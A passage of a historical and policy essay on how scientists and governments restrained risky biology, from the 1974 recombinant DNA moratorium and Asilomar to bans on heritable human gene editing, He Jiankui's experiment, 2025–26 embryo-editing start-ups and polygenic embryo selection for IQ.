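The remaining possible explanations are the character of the field and the terms of the moratorium. The field was small, and the eleven people who signed the 1974 letter were among its leaders. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace quotes, thinks a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach in a larger and more competitive field. Social pressure was strong. Cohen complained that people with contrary views at Asilomar were "afraid to say so", and Boyer called the meeting a nightmare. But the pressure did not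 always push scientists towards caution. When Andrew Lewis held back his virus hybrids, Watson threatened to denounce him to the NIH's director, to the journal Science and to Congress.

Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists also tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. This made a joint halt more attractive than separate ones, because each scientist gave up work he thought harmless and in return others gave up work he thought risky. Pollack admitted that he was free to raise the alarm because his career did not depend on the technique, and that otherwise he would probably have found a reason not to worry.

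Biologists probably obeyed mainly because of the moratorium's terms. The committee deliberately asked for little. Baltimore said that it made a firm request only about the two classes of experiment whose dangers seemed obvious, and a weaker one about copying animal DNA because a stronger demand would have been harder to get accepted. The letter also announced a meeting for early 1975, so biologists could expect a decision within months. Cook-Deegan compares the moratorium to motor racing, where drivers will "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" but would resist a permanent limit on their engines. UCSF's experience supports him. The guidelines were less than a year old when they got in the way of a race for a major prize, and Ullrich kept working for weeks after learning that his plasmid had no certificate.

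### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

Private companies could legally ignore the NIH, but Baltimore says everyone in the industry obeyed every recommendation of its committee, and Berg thinks companies complied better than almost any university. Both men were recalling events from decades earlier, and neither offers independent evidence. Still, nobody seems to have documented a company that defied the rules.

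Berg says companies followed the safety rules on recombinant DNA because they feared local protests. If people living near a plant had learned that the firm was dodging the rules, they would have picketed it and might have closed it down. Building very secure facilities was cheaper than risking that, and companies could afford them more easily than universities could. Companies also had little to give up at first, because for five or ten years, Berg says, most corporate laboratories employed nobody who understood the technique.

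Later, companies had more to gain from the NIH's approval. The guidelines barred anyone they covered from growing more than ten litres of certain recombinant bacteria without the committee's permission, and making a drug takes far more than that. In January 1980 the NIH added a section on voluntary compliance. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, companies could register experiments, have new bacteria and plasmids certified, and count on the NIH to protect their trade secrets. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, and the drug company Eli Lilly both submitted proposals. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, writes that Fredrickson was satisfied that the committee had helped to prevent delays between laboratory and factory. *Human insulin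 from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) describes how work on the first commercial health product made with recombinant DNA began before there were any federal guidelines for large-scale production, and what steps were taken to win acceptance for it.

Companies were also less free to ignore the guidelines than the word "voluntary" suggests. Several towns and two states turned the guidelines into law. In December 1978 the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug can be sold in the United States, announced that it intended to propose regulations for recombinant DNA. Companies that hoped to sell drugs therefore had a strong reason to avoid looking reckless.

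### Cambridge holds its own inquiry

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a containment laboratory for genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting with Harvard and suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council held a hearing that summer that lasted until one in the morning. Two weeks later it voted for a three-month moratorium on all work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that needed either of the two highest levels of physical containment, P3 and P4. It later extended the moratorium to six months.

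The council also appointed a review board of residents. According to Talbot, it included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a nurse, an engineer, a physician, a social worker and a professor of urban policy, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They visited laboratories, staged a debate between Nobel laureates and heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council adopted their report in February. Princeton, Amherst, Waltham, Berkeley, Emeryville, New York State and Maryland also made the guidelines mandatory.

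Cambridge imposed a legally binding halt on two of the field's leading centres, against the wishes of most of the scientists there. The halt ran past its original three months, but the council lifted it after the review board reported. The board, made up of laypeople with no stake in the research, reached roughly the same conclusion about laboratory safety as the scientists at Asilomar. This is some evidence that the scientists had not simply been lenient with themselves.

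### Sixteen bills and no law

In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy asked President Gerald Ford to make sure that everyone, including private industry, followed the guidelines. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which recommended new legislation the following year. In March 1977 protesters disrupted a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences by singing "We shall not be cloned". By then, Cook-Deegan writes, people in Washington assumed that Congress would pass a law and argued only about what kind.

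Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed prison terms and fines of up to $50,000 for breaking the guidelines. Kennedy wanted a national commission of eleven people, most of them not scientists, to license laboratories. Some bills would have stopped all the research until somebody had assessed the risks. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) records that two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither chamber voted on them. Senator Adlai Stevenson's bill of January 1980, which would only have required private laboratories to notify the government of their work, also failed.

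Berg said that the founding of Genentech and its first sale of shares completely changed the situation, because a ban suddenly looked like an attack on a promising industry. The dates do not fit this explanation very well. Genentech was founded in 1976, before most of the bills, and did not sell shares to the public until October 1980, about two years after Kennedy had given up on his bill. Commercial hopes may well have helped, particularly once scientists had copied the insulin and growth hormone genes. But Cook-Deegan also points to a well-organised lobbying campaign by scientists, the NIH's decision to put more non-scientists on its committee, and growing agreement that accidents were unlikely to be serious.

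### The rules are loosened step by step

Much of that agreement dates from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there concluded that the laboratory strain K12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH then took eighteen months to revise its guidelines, partly because the 1976 version had no procedure for changing them. Walters thinks this omission did more damage than the strictness of the original rules, because any proposal to relax the rules looked like an attempt to break them.

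| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemption of the least hazardous, and a procedure for future changes |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many experiments with K12, which about 80% of studies used, and less reporting to the NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for experiments with other host organisms |
| July 1981 | Exemption of research with K12 and a few other hosts |
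| April 1982 | Simpler rules with fewer prior approvals, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Some of the people who had called for caution now wanted to relax the rules further. In April 1981 Baltimore and a colleague, Allan Campbell, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory. Distillations says that the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, but Johnson's and Talbot's accounts from the time contradict this.

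The evidence for loosening the rules was uneven. In an unpublished letter drafted in February 1978, Berg pointed out that more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA had shown no sign of harm. This was weak evidence against rare hazards. If each study had an independent chance $p$ of causing visible harm, the chance of 250 harmless studies in a row would be $(1-p)^{250}$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ is above about 1.2%. A hazard that turned up once in a thousand studies could easily have escaped notice. The case for loosening the rules therefore depended mainly on the argument that K12 could not become dangerous. Fredrickson later observed that the original restrictions had made the risks harder to measure by limiting the relevant experiments. The record is much stronger now. By 2004, Berg estimated, scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments, and nobody had documented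 a hazard to public health.

The restrictions lasted about as long as their purpose required. The moratorium was meant to cover the time until the meeting, and the guidelines were meant to start strict and relax as knowledge improved. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH's committee together set the field back by two or three years at most. Watson remembered the period less kindly, as a couple of years in which he thought only about regulations. The episode is evidence that scientists will accept a delay of that length, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a prohibition lasting decades.

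### What the restrictions achieved

The restrictions changed what scientists did. UCSF's scientists waited for the NIH to certify a better plasmid, and Ullrich had to repeat his experiment with a worse one. Grace's report is the most careful evaluation available of whether the restrictions made anyone safer. Her sources include interviews with Berg, Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church. MIRI, the AI safety institute that published the report, noted that nobody had separately vetted its conclusions.

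Grace finds that the feared hazards were close to non-existent, so the precautions can't have prevented a disaster. She does not think the scientists were foolish to take them. Berg told her that most members of his committee privately believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but none of them could say the risk was zero. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better.

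She then asks how well the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real but had looked the same to the people at Asilomar. She thinks they would have helped somewhat, but less than the scientists believed. Biologists had usually disabled bacteria by removing a gene needed to make an essential nutrient, assuming the bacteria would starve outside the laboratory. Church and his colleagues recently tested this assumption and found a flaw. Ordinary *E. coli* in sewers and the human gut still make the nutrient, and when they break open, the disabled strain can live on their contents.

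How much a partly effective precaution is worth depends on the hazard. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and safety procedures that halve the chance. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures prevent half the harm. If it would destroy civilisation, they buy the world about a month. In general, if the chance of an escape in any month is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ months without one is

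$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one half, the chance of getting through a year is about 1 in 4,000. To raise that chance to 90%, $p$ would have to be below 0.9%. The kind of containment agreed at Asilomar suits hazards that a laboratory can survive and learn from, but it would have to be nearly perfect against something that needs to escape only once.

Grace also considers what the scientists would have done if closer inspection had made the experiments look much more dangerous. They could have moved many experiments into stricter categories, and they did rule out a few altogether. Abandoning most of the field would have been a far larger sacrifice, and Grace doubts that these smaller successes are much evidence of whether they would have made it. Some of the scientists opposed any restriction on research on principle, and many were anxious to resume their experiments and keep the government out,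 all of which would have made stopping harder. They might have stopped anyway if the danger had been clear. If they had shared only a suspicion of moderate risk, Grace thinks they could have either stopped or continued.

The most definite benefit was to general laboratory safety. Recombinant DNA research had attracted biochemists with no training in handling microbes, who sucked up cultures by mouth through glass tubes and poured gallons of live bacteria down the sink. The guidelines forced them to learn safer habits, which also protected people from ordinary germs. Berg thinks openness also won scientists a good deal of public trust. Baltimore, however, thinks attention to engineered organisms may have distracted people from natural ones, which he considers more promising as weapons.

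### Did the scientists define the problem too narrowly?

Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy in 1982, criticised Asilomar for dealing only with the hazards of experiments that the participants wanted to do. The agenda left out weapons, the genetic engineering of people and commercial uses. Most of those attending came from fields that stood to benefit, while nobody represented environmental groups and hardly anyone came from public health. Krimsky thought this was deliberate, because the organisers were worried about losing control of the issue. For instance, they refused to publish the full report of the working group on plasmids in case it looked like a minority report. Baltimore had warned that if the scientists could not agree, others would decide for them.

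The criticism revived when biologists began to cite Asilomar as a precedent for governing human gene editing. Hurlbut wrote *Limits of Responsibility* (2015) after a group of biologists and ethicists, who called themselves "interested stakeholders", proposed a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. He and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, have argued that scientists who treat such questions as matters of technical risk have already decided much of what the public might want to debate.

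Berg and Baltimore say the meeting succeeded because they kept its scope narrow. The participants could discuss how long a bacterium survives in the gut and change their minds in response to evidence, whereas later conferences on embryonic stem cells made no progress because people could not agree about when life begins. Baltimore adds that the scientists felt unqualified to answer moral questions for everyone else. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that human genetic engineering had seemed too remote to take up in a short meeting.

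The two sides are largely compatible. Leaving out the hardest questions probably did make agreement possible, but it also makes the agreement poor evidence that scientists could settle those questions. Omitting weapons had a drawback. The working group on plasmids had wanted an international treaty banning military uses, and after the meeting Baltimore wrote to a US arms control official to ask whether the existing treaty covered them. In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee decided against adding a weapons ban to its guidelines, reasoning that a 1972 convention, which the Soviet Union had also adopted, already covered the issue. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that weapons scientists there had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer biological weapons.

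In February 2025 about 300 people, roughly twice as many as in 1975, met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers made a point of inviting young researchers and people from many countries. Participants quoted in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) respected the original meeting but did not expect anyone to repeat it. Luis Campos, a historian and one of the organisers, said it had become "this mythical sort of event" that people invoke for many purposes. Michael Imperiale, of the University of Michigan, thought it had been right to leave the matter to experts in 1975, when very few people did this work. He no longer thinks researchers alone should decide, and he finds another Asilomar hard to imagine now that the tools are cheap and widely available. The 1975 rules also assumed that recombinant organisms would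 stay in the laboratory. John Marken, a researcher at the California Institute of Technology, pointed out that some biologists now want to design microbes to live in the open, for example in concrete, where they would repair cracks.

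## How did rules keep heritable human gene editing rare?

The organisers of Asilomar kept human genetic engineering off the agenda, and restrictions on it developed separately. No worldwide ban exists, but governments, funders and scientific bodies have kept adding rules since 1985, nearly all of them aimed at starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Many countries let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory, usually if they stop within two weeks of fertilisation.

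### American funding rules and the budget clause

In 1985 the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had drafted the 1976 guidelines, published advice for doctors who wanted to try gene therapy. The committee would consider proposals to alter somatic cells, the body cells that pass no genes on to children, but would "not at present entertain" proposals to alter the germline. Russell's date of 2000 for the NIH's refusal is therefore fifteen years too late. The refusal had almost no effect on scientists' work in 1985, because nobody had a reliable way of changing a gene in a human embryo. It also applied only to institutions that took NIH money.

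In *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), the NIH announced a plan to abolish the committee and give up its own power to approve gene therapy experiments. The NIH did give up that power, leaving the decision mainly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the committee survived with a smaller role.

Congress has added two restrictions through annual spending bills. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment of 1996 stops the health department from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos, though scientists can still do such research with private money. The second, the Aderholt Amendment, deals with pregnancy. Congress first passed it in December 2015 and, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), has attached the roughly 100-word clause to its spending bills every year since.

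Anyone who wants to test a new biological product on people must apply to the FDA, and may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. The clause forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application for research in which an embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification", and treats any such application as if the agency had never received it. The 30 days therefore never begin, and no trial can lawfully start, however good the evidence of safety.

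Because the clause lasts only as long as the spending bill, Congress has to keep renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full committee put it back within weeks. If the clause lapsed, the FDA could read applications but could still reject them. Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar's narrow agenda, told Undark that the amendment has "held a line" while people discuss whether the halt should become permanent. He thinks that discussion has a long way to go and that scientists are losing interest in it.

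### What other countries prohibit

Europe's main instrument is a treaty, the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. Article 13 allows modification of the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". This rules out heritable editing even to prevent a fatal disease. The word "aim" means that the article still permits treatments such as chemotherapy, which can damage eggs or sperm as a side effect. Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022) counts 29 countries that have signed and ratified the convention, and reports that a long re-examination of Article 13 concluded that it was not out of date. Britain, China and the United States are not parties.

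Many countries also have their own laws. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) lists Germany, Canada and Australia. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 allows prison sentences of up to five years, and Canada's 2004 law allows up to ten.

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest count of these rules. It searched for laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. It classified each country's policies on starting a pregnancy separately from those on work confined to the laboratory.

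| Policy | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory work only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy on this use | 18 | 56 |

In the first section's terms, these are mostly bans on deployment and the clinical trials leading up to it. Only 23 countries forbid the research that would make deployment possible. In 2016, for example, Britain's fertility regulator licensed Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, to edit embryos during their first days of development, although British law forbids anyone to implant them. Chinese rules also allow the research but forbid implantation, according to *What is genomic medicine?*. Laboratory methods have therefore kept improving under the bans. In June 2026 a group led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported changing single letters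 of two genes in human embryos with relatively high efficiency, though the Center for Genetics and Society notes that the preprint ended with a warning about any move to the clinic. It would be more accurate to say that people refrained from using germline editing than from researching it, although Russell cites it as a case of people refraining from an area of research.

The figure of 75 prohibitions also mixes criminal laws with much weaker documents. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes an earlier survey of 39 countries, which found 25 bans based on legislation and four, including China's, based on guidelines, which are harder to enforce and easier to amend than laws. Two of the 2020 survey's four authors work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, but the team published the passages it based each classification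 on, so sceptics can check them.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since 2020. A new one would need to account for South Africa, whose 2024 research ethics guidelines set conditions for studies of heritable editing. Baylis and a colleague warned in The Conversation that South Africa appeared to have become the first country to explicitly allow such research, but others read its existing health law as still prohibiting it.

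### He Jiankui's experiment

CRISPR, a gene-editing method introduced in 2012, uses a short guide molecule to lead a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it often disables the gene. By early 2015 there were rumours, soon confirmed, that scientists in China had tried CRISPR on human embryos. According to Hurlbut, the rumours prompted the Napa group to call for a worldwide moratorium.

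Scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington that December. The organisers avoided the word "moratorium" but said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use until scientists had dealt with safety and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. In 2017 a committee of the US academies said that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, few other groups went that far, and most opposed heritable editing for the time being.

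He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, took the 2017 report as encouragement. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, though one couple later withdrew. He targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people inherit two copies of the gene with a particular stretch missing, which makes them resistant to most strains of the virus.

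The couples did not need the procedure to have healthy children, since clinics can wash sperm to keep the father's virus out. He Jiankui wanted to protect the children from infection later in life, so some scientists called the change enhancement, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025). He also failed to reproduce the natural mutation. One of the twin girls, born in October 2018, had new, untested changes in both copies of the gene. The other had one normal copy, so she probably gained little or no resistance. A third child was born to another couple in 2019.

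Chinese investigators and the court found that He Jiankui's team had forged an ethics certificate. China barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had other men give blood in place of the fathers. Some of the doctors who performed the IVF did not know that the embryos had been edited. He was on unpaid leave from his university and listed the experiment in China's public clinical trial register only in November 2018, after the twins were born.

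He Jiankui was less secretive with colleagues abroad. Two scientists at Stanford University, Stephen Quake and Matthew Porteus, knew of his plans. Both said they had urged him to get proper approval or stop, and Stanford later cleared them of misconduct. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want to hear more, but he stayed on as an adviser. None of them warned the public, and it is not obvious whom they should have told. In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a confidential channel for reporting such cases.

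The public learned of the experiment on 25 November 2018, when MIT Technology Review found the entry in the trial register. He Jiankui had already given interviews to the Associated Press and recorded videos announcing the births. He was due to speak in Hong Kong that week at the second international summit, whose organisers had invited him without knowing about the experiment. David Baltimore, who had helped to run Asilomar, chaired the organising committee. Baltimore and the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge recall the episode in a chapter of Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025). The organisers let He Jiankui speak to about 400 participants and nearly 100 reporters and photographers, with more than a million people watching online. Baltimore then called the experiment irresponsible and said there had been "a failure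 of self-regulation".

He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. It sentenced one colleague to two years and gave another a suspended sentence of eighteen months. The charge was illegal medical practice, because China then had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo. The new offence, with a maximum of seven years in prison, took effect in March 2021, although Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, dates the change in the law to before He's conviction. The government's 2024 ethical guidelines also rule out clinical research on heritable editing. He has left prison and, Foong reports, continues to do gene-editing research without government support.

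The affair is poor evidence that anyone can detect a breach. No inspector, ethics committee or funder caught He Jiankui. A journalist found him because he had registered the trial, which he did because he wanted recognition. A clinic that secretly sold edited embryos to rich clients would have no such motive. Russell's claim that the research has not gone underground can mean only that nobody has found it there. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge know of no later attempts, but they point out that no one can monitor the whole world, and they are reluctant to credit the summit statements for the restraint.

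The case is more encouraging as evidence about deterrence. Before 2018 the Chinese rule was a ministry guideline with no criminal penalty, and He Jiankui seems to have expected praise. Afterwards everyone in the field knew that a breach could mean prison and the end of a career. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Moscow biologist who ran a gene-editing laboratory at a large fertility centre, told Nature that he intended to implant embryos with an edited CCR5 gene, and later that he would help deaf couples to have hearing children. The Russian health ministry said that it was too early to approve such work. Rebrikov said that he would wait for permission, and no birth is known to have followed. His restraint is useful evidence because he had both the skill and the wish to go ahead.

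### Why governments did not adopt a moratorium in 2019

The Hong Kong summit ended with an ambiguous statement. The organisers still called clinical use irresponsible "at this time", but also said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. To critics this sounded like planning more experiments in the same week that the first had become public.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries replied in Nature with a call for a global moratorium. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* names Eric Lander, Zhang Feng and Emmanuelle Charpentier among them, and notes that the group supported laboratory research on embryos and the editing of somatic cells. The group wanted each government to pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, but did not ask for a treaty or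 a permanent ban. After that period, a country could permit clinical use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, justified the use and established that its citizens broadly agreed.

Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, supported the proposed moratorium. But it needed governments to act, and no intergovernmental body took it up. The obvious candidate was the WHO, which had just set up an expert committee on the subject. Margaret Hamburg, one of the committee's chairs, said that a vague moratorium was not the answer, and the committee concentrated on a register of research and a framework for oversight. In July 2019 the WHO's director-general asked regulators everywhere not to allow further clinical work until its implications had been properly considered. This request was close to a moratorium in substance, but it was not binding.

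The scientists were also divided, including the leaders of Asilomar. Paul Berg signed the call for a moratorium, while Baltimore opposed it because he wanted rules that could change easily as knowledge improved. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR, preferred strict regulation. She thought that a moratorium had no definite end and offered no route to responsible use, although the proposal tried to supply both. The American and British academies set up a commission to describe an acceptable first trial. Its 2020 report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, found that nobody could yet edit embryos reliably enough for such a trial.

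Differences between countries made a common rule harder still. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) describes differing values and health-care priorities as a central problem for international governance. Most governments with a policy on heritable editing already prohibited what the moratorium would have, so they probably saw little to gain from negotiating. In 1974, by contrast, Berg's committee needed only the cooperation of working biologists, whom it could reach with one letter.

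The WHO published its framework in 2021 and promised to review it after three years. According to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, no review had appeared by the end of 2025, and global governance remained fragmented and largely voluntary. The third summit, in London in March 2023, was stricter in tone than the second. Its organisers said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" and that neither the governance nor the safety standards were in place.

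### The embryo-editing companies of 2025 and 2026

For six years after He's announcement, individual scientists were the people most likely to break the rules. In 2025, companies appeared whose business depended on changing the rules or getting round them. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who had spent years editing embryos at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone trying to bring the technique to the clinic until, "suddenly, in 2025, there are more than one".

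Cathy Tie's company was the first to announce such plans publicly, according to NPR (2025). She called it Manhattan Project and later Manhattan Genomics, and said she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency". The company lobbied for changes to the Aderholt Amendment and the ban on federal funding. It closed in March 2026 after what Tie described as a conflict between its founders. She then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and under independent ethical review.

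A better-funded rival, Preventive, has raised about $30 million, according to Business Standard (2025). Its backers include Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder, said in a statement that editing to prevent disease could be "one of the most important health technologies of the century" if it proves safe, as Piquard (2026) reports in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*. Preventive's executives have said in private that they had identified a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington called that inaccurate and told reporters that there would be no baby until research had shown the method to be safe, according to KQED.

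Other entrepreneurs are open about wanting enhancement. Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio was raising money that June. The company asks on its website why only the smart should have smart genes. Max Berry of Nucleostream told a meeting in Berkeley, California, that using gene editing to prevent disease was hardly worth the trouble, because most couples at risk can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

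Patent licences are another obstacle for these companies. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the most precise versions of CRISPR, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using the technology to modify the human germline. Non-profit institutions do not need a licence for internal research, so the condition mainly affects companies. A patent is useful for control because its owner can sue without waiting for a legislature, but it expires and applies only in the countries that granted it.

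Firms that develop gene therapies for existing patients have their own reasons to want the newcomers stopped. In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents the industry, joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year international moratorium. The three groups estimated that understanding the risks would "take much more than a decade". They repeated the call in November, after news of the companies' plans, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They asked journals, funders and regulators to deny recognition to anyone working outside the established frameworks, and warned that such ventures could undermine public trust in all genetic medicine.

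No government has adopted the ten-year moratorium itself. Some observers told NPR in 2025 that the Trump administration might loosen the American rules because it dislikes regulation and supports fertility treatment. But *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported in late September 2026 that the practice was still against the law and that Origin Genomics was testing its technology in cells.

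A company may find it easier to leave the country. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries in the 2020 survey whose bans have possible exceptions. Bootstrap Bio has talked of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that with enough money somebody could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

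One American doctor has already used this route for a related procedure, mitochondrial replacement. A doctor moves the mother's chromosomes into a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit faulty DNA from the mother's mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The Aderholt Amendment blocks trials of the procedure in the United States, while British regulations have allowed it since 2015. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, prepared an embryo this way and had it transferred to the mother in Mexico. She gave birth to a boy in April 2016. In August 2017, the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure.

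## Was human enhancement forbidden, or just too difficult?

Hardly anyone has tried to enhance a child by editing an embryo, and nearly every country with a policy on edited pregnancies forbids them. But people also had other reasons to hold back. Enhancement may have been impossible, or few people may have wanted it. These possible explanations overlap, but each leads us to expect something different.

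| Possible main cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Scientists had no precise editing tool before 2012 | Attempts soon after 2012, whatever the rules |
| Thousands of genes each affect a trait slightly | Attempts to change single genes, but none to raise intelligence or height |
| Editing might harm the child | No births even where the law is silent, and quick uptake of any safer method |
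| Results take decades to appear | Little demand for any genetic choice about adult traits |
| Enhancement makes little money | No investors, even for lawful methods |
| Twentieth-century eugenics left people revolted | The same reluctance about every method, lawful or not |
| The rules stopped people | Skilled people who want to go ahead but wait, lobby or move abroad |

### One tool and thousands of genes

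Before CRISPR, scientists who wanted to cut DNA at a chosen place usually had to engineer a new protein for each target, and few laboratories could do it. The lack of an easier tool is almost enough to explain the restraint before 2012, but it doesn't explain why He Jiankui has had no known imitators.

He Jiankui tried to change one gene. Raising intelligence would mean changing a great many. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, puts the share of the variation in intelligence scores that common genetic variants can explain at a third or more. Suppose 10,000 variants account for that third, each with two equally common versions and all with effects of the same size. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225 and the variants account for 75. Each one contributes 0.0075. If $a$ is the effect of changing one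 copy of one variant, then

$$\frac{a^2}{2} = 0.0075, \qquad a \approx 0.12 \text{ IQ points}$$

A gain of seven points would take nearly sixty accurate changes in a single embryo. Real effects are unequal, so an editor could make fewer changes by starting with the largest, but in June 2026 the Columbia University group changed letters in two genes. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

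Anyone editing genes would also need to know which DNA letters to change. Geneticists look for these by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people. They usually find a marker that people tend to inherit together with the letter that affects the trait, so changing the marker alone would achieve nothing.

The lack of children edited for intelligence is no evidence of restraint, because nobody has been able to produce one. Single-gene changes such as He Jiankui's are possible, however, so the other explanations still matter for those.

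### Selling embryo selection

A marker is good enough for choosing among embryos. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), takes a few cells from each and sends the DNA for analysis. A company adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to produce a polygenic score, which predicts a trait or the risk of a disease. The parents then decide which embryo to transfer.

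Embryo selection is a useful comparison because it faces only some of the obstacles to editing. It needs no editing tool, and nobody alters the child's DNA. But parents still have to use IVF and wait decades to see the adult, and choosing a child for intelligence also invites comparison with eugenics. American law blocks any trial of an edited pregnancy but lets companies sell the genetic scores used to choose embryos. If delay, lack of profit or revulsion had been enough to prevent enhancement, they should have prevented embryo selection too.

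In 2021 Genomic Prediction, which was then selling forecasts of disease, announced the first baby chosen with a polygenic score, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Companies that score embryos for intelligence soon followed. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Heliospect Genomics charged tens of thousands of dollars, and its staff told undercover campaigners that screening could raise a child's IQ by more than six points. In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, launched a $5,999 service that ranked embryos by IQ, height and eye colour as well as health. Nucleus acknowledged in its own materials that the IQ predictions were "limited in accuracy", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *‘You Can Even Name Your Embryo’*. By December it was charging $8,999 for up to 20 embryos, according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up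 offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*.

According to WAER (2026), Orchid Health, in California, calculates only health risks, while Herasight, in North Carolina, also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ. *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ* (Small, 2026) gives $50,000 as the top price in the industry. IVF costs extra, at tens of thousands of dollars per cycle according to Live Science (2026).

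### How many IQ points selection can add

The expected gain depends on the number of embryos and on how well the score predicts IQ. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts across the population. The predictions then have a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{R^2}$ points. Embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. On average their scores have half the variance, which brings the standard deviation down to $15\sqrt{R^2/2}$. If $E(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ embryos instead of one at random should add

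$$15 \times E(n) \times \sqrt{R^2/2}$$

For ten embryos $E(n)$ is 1.54. The best scores of 2018 had an $R^2$ of about 0.05, so the gain was

$$15 \times 1.54 \times \sqrt{0.025} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

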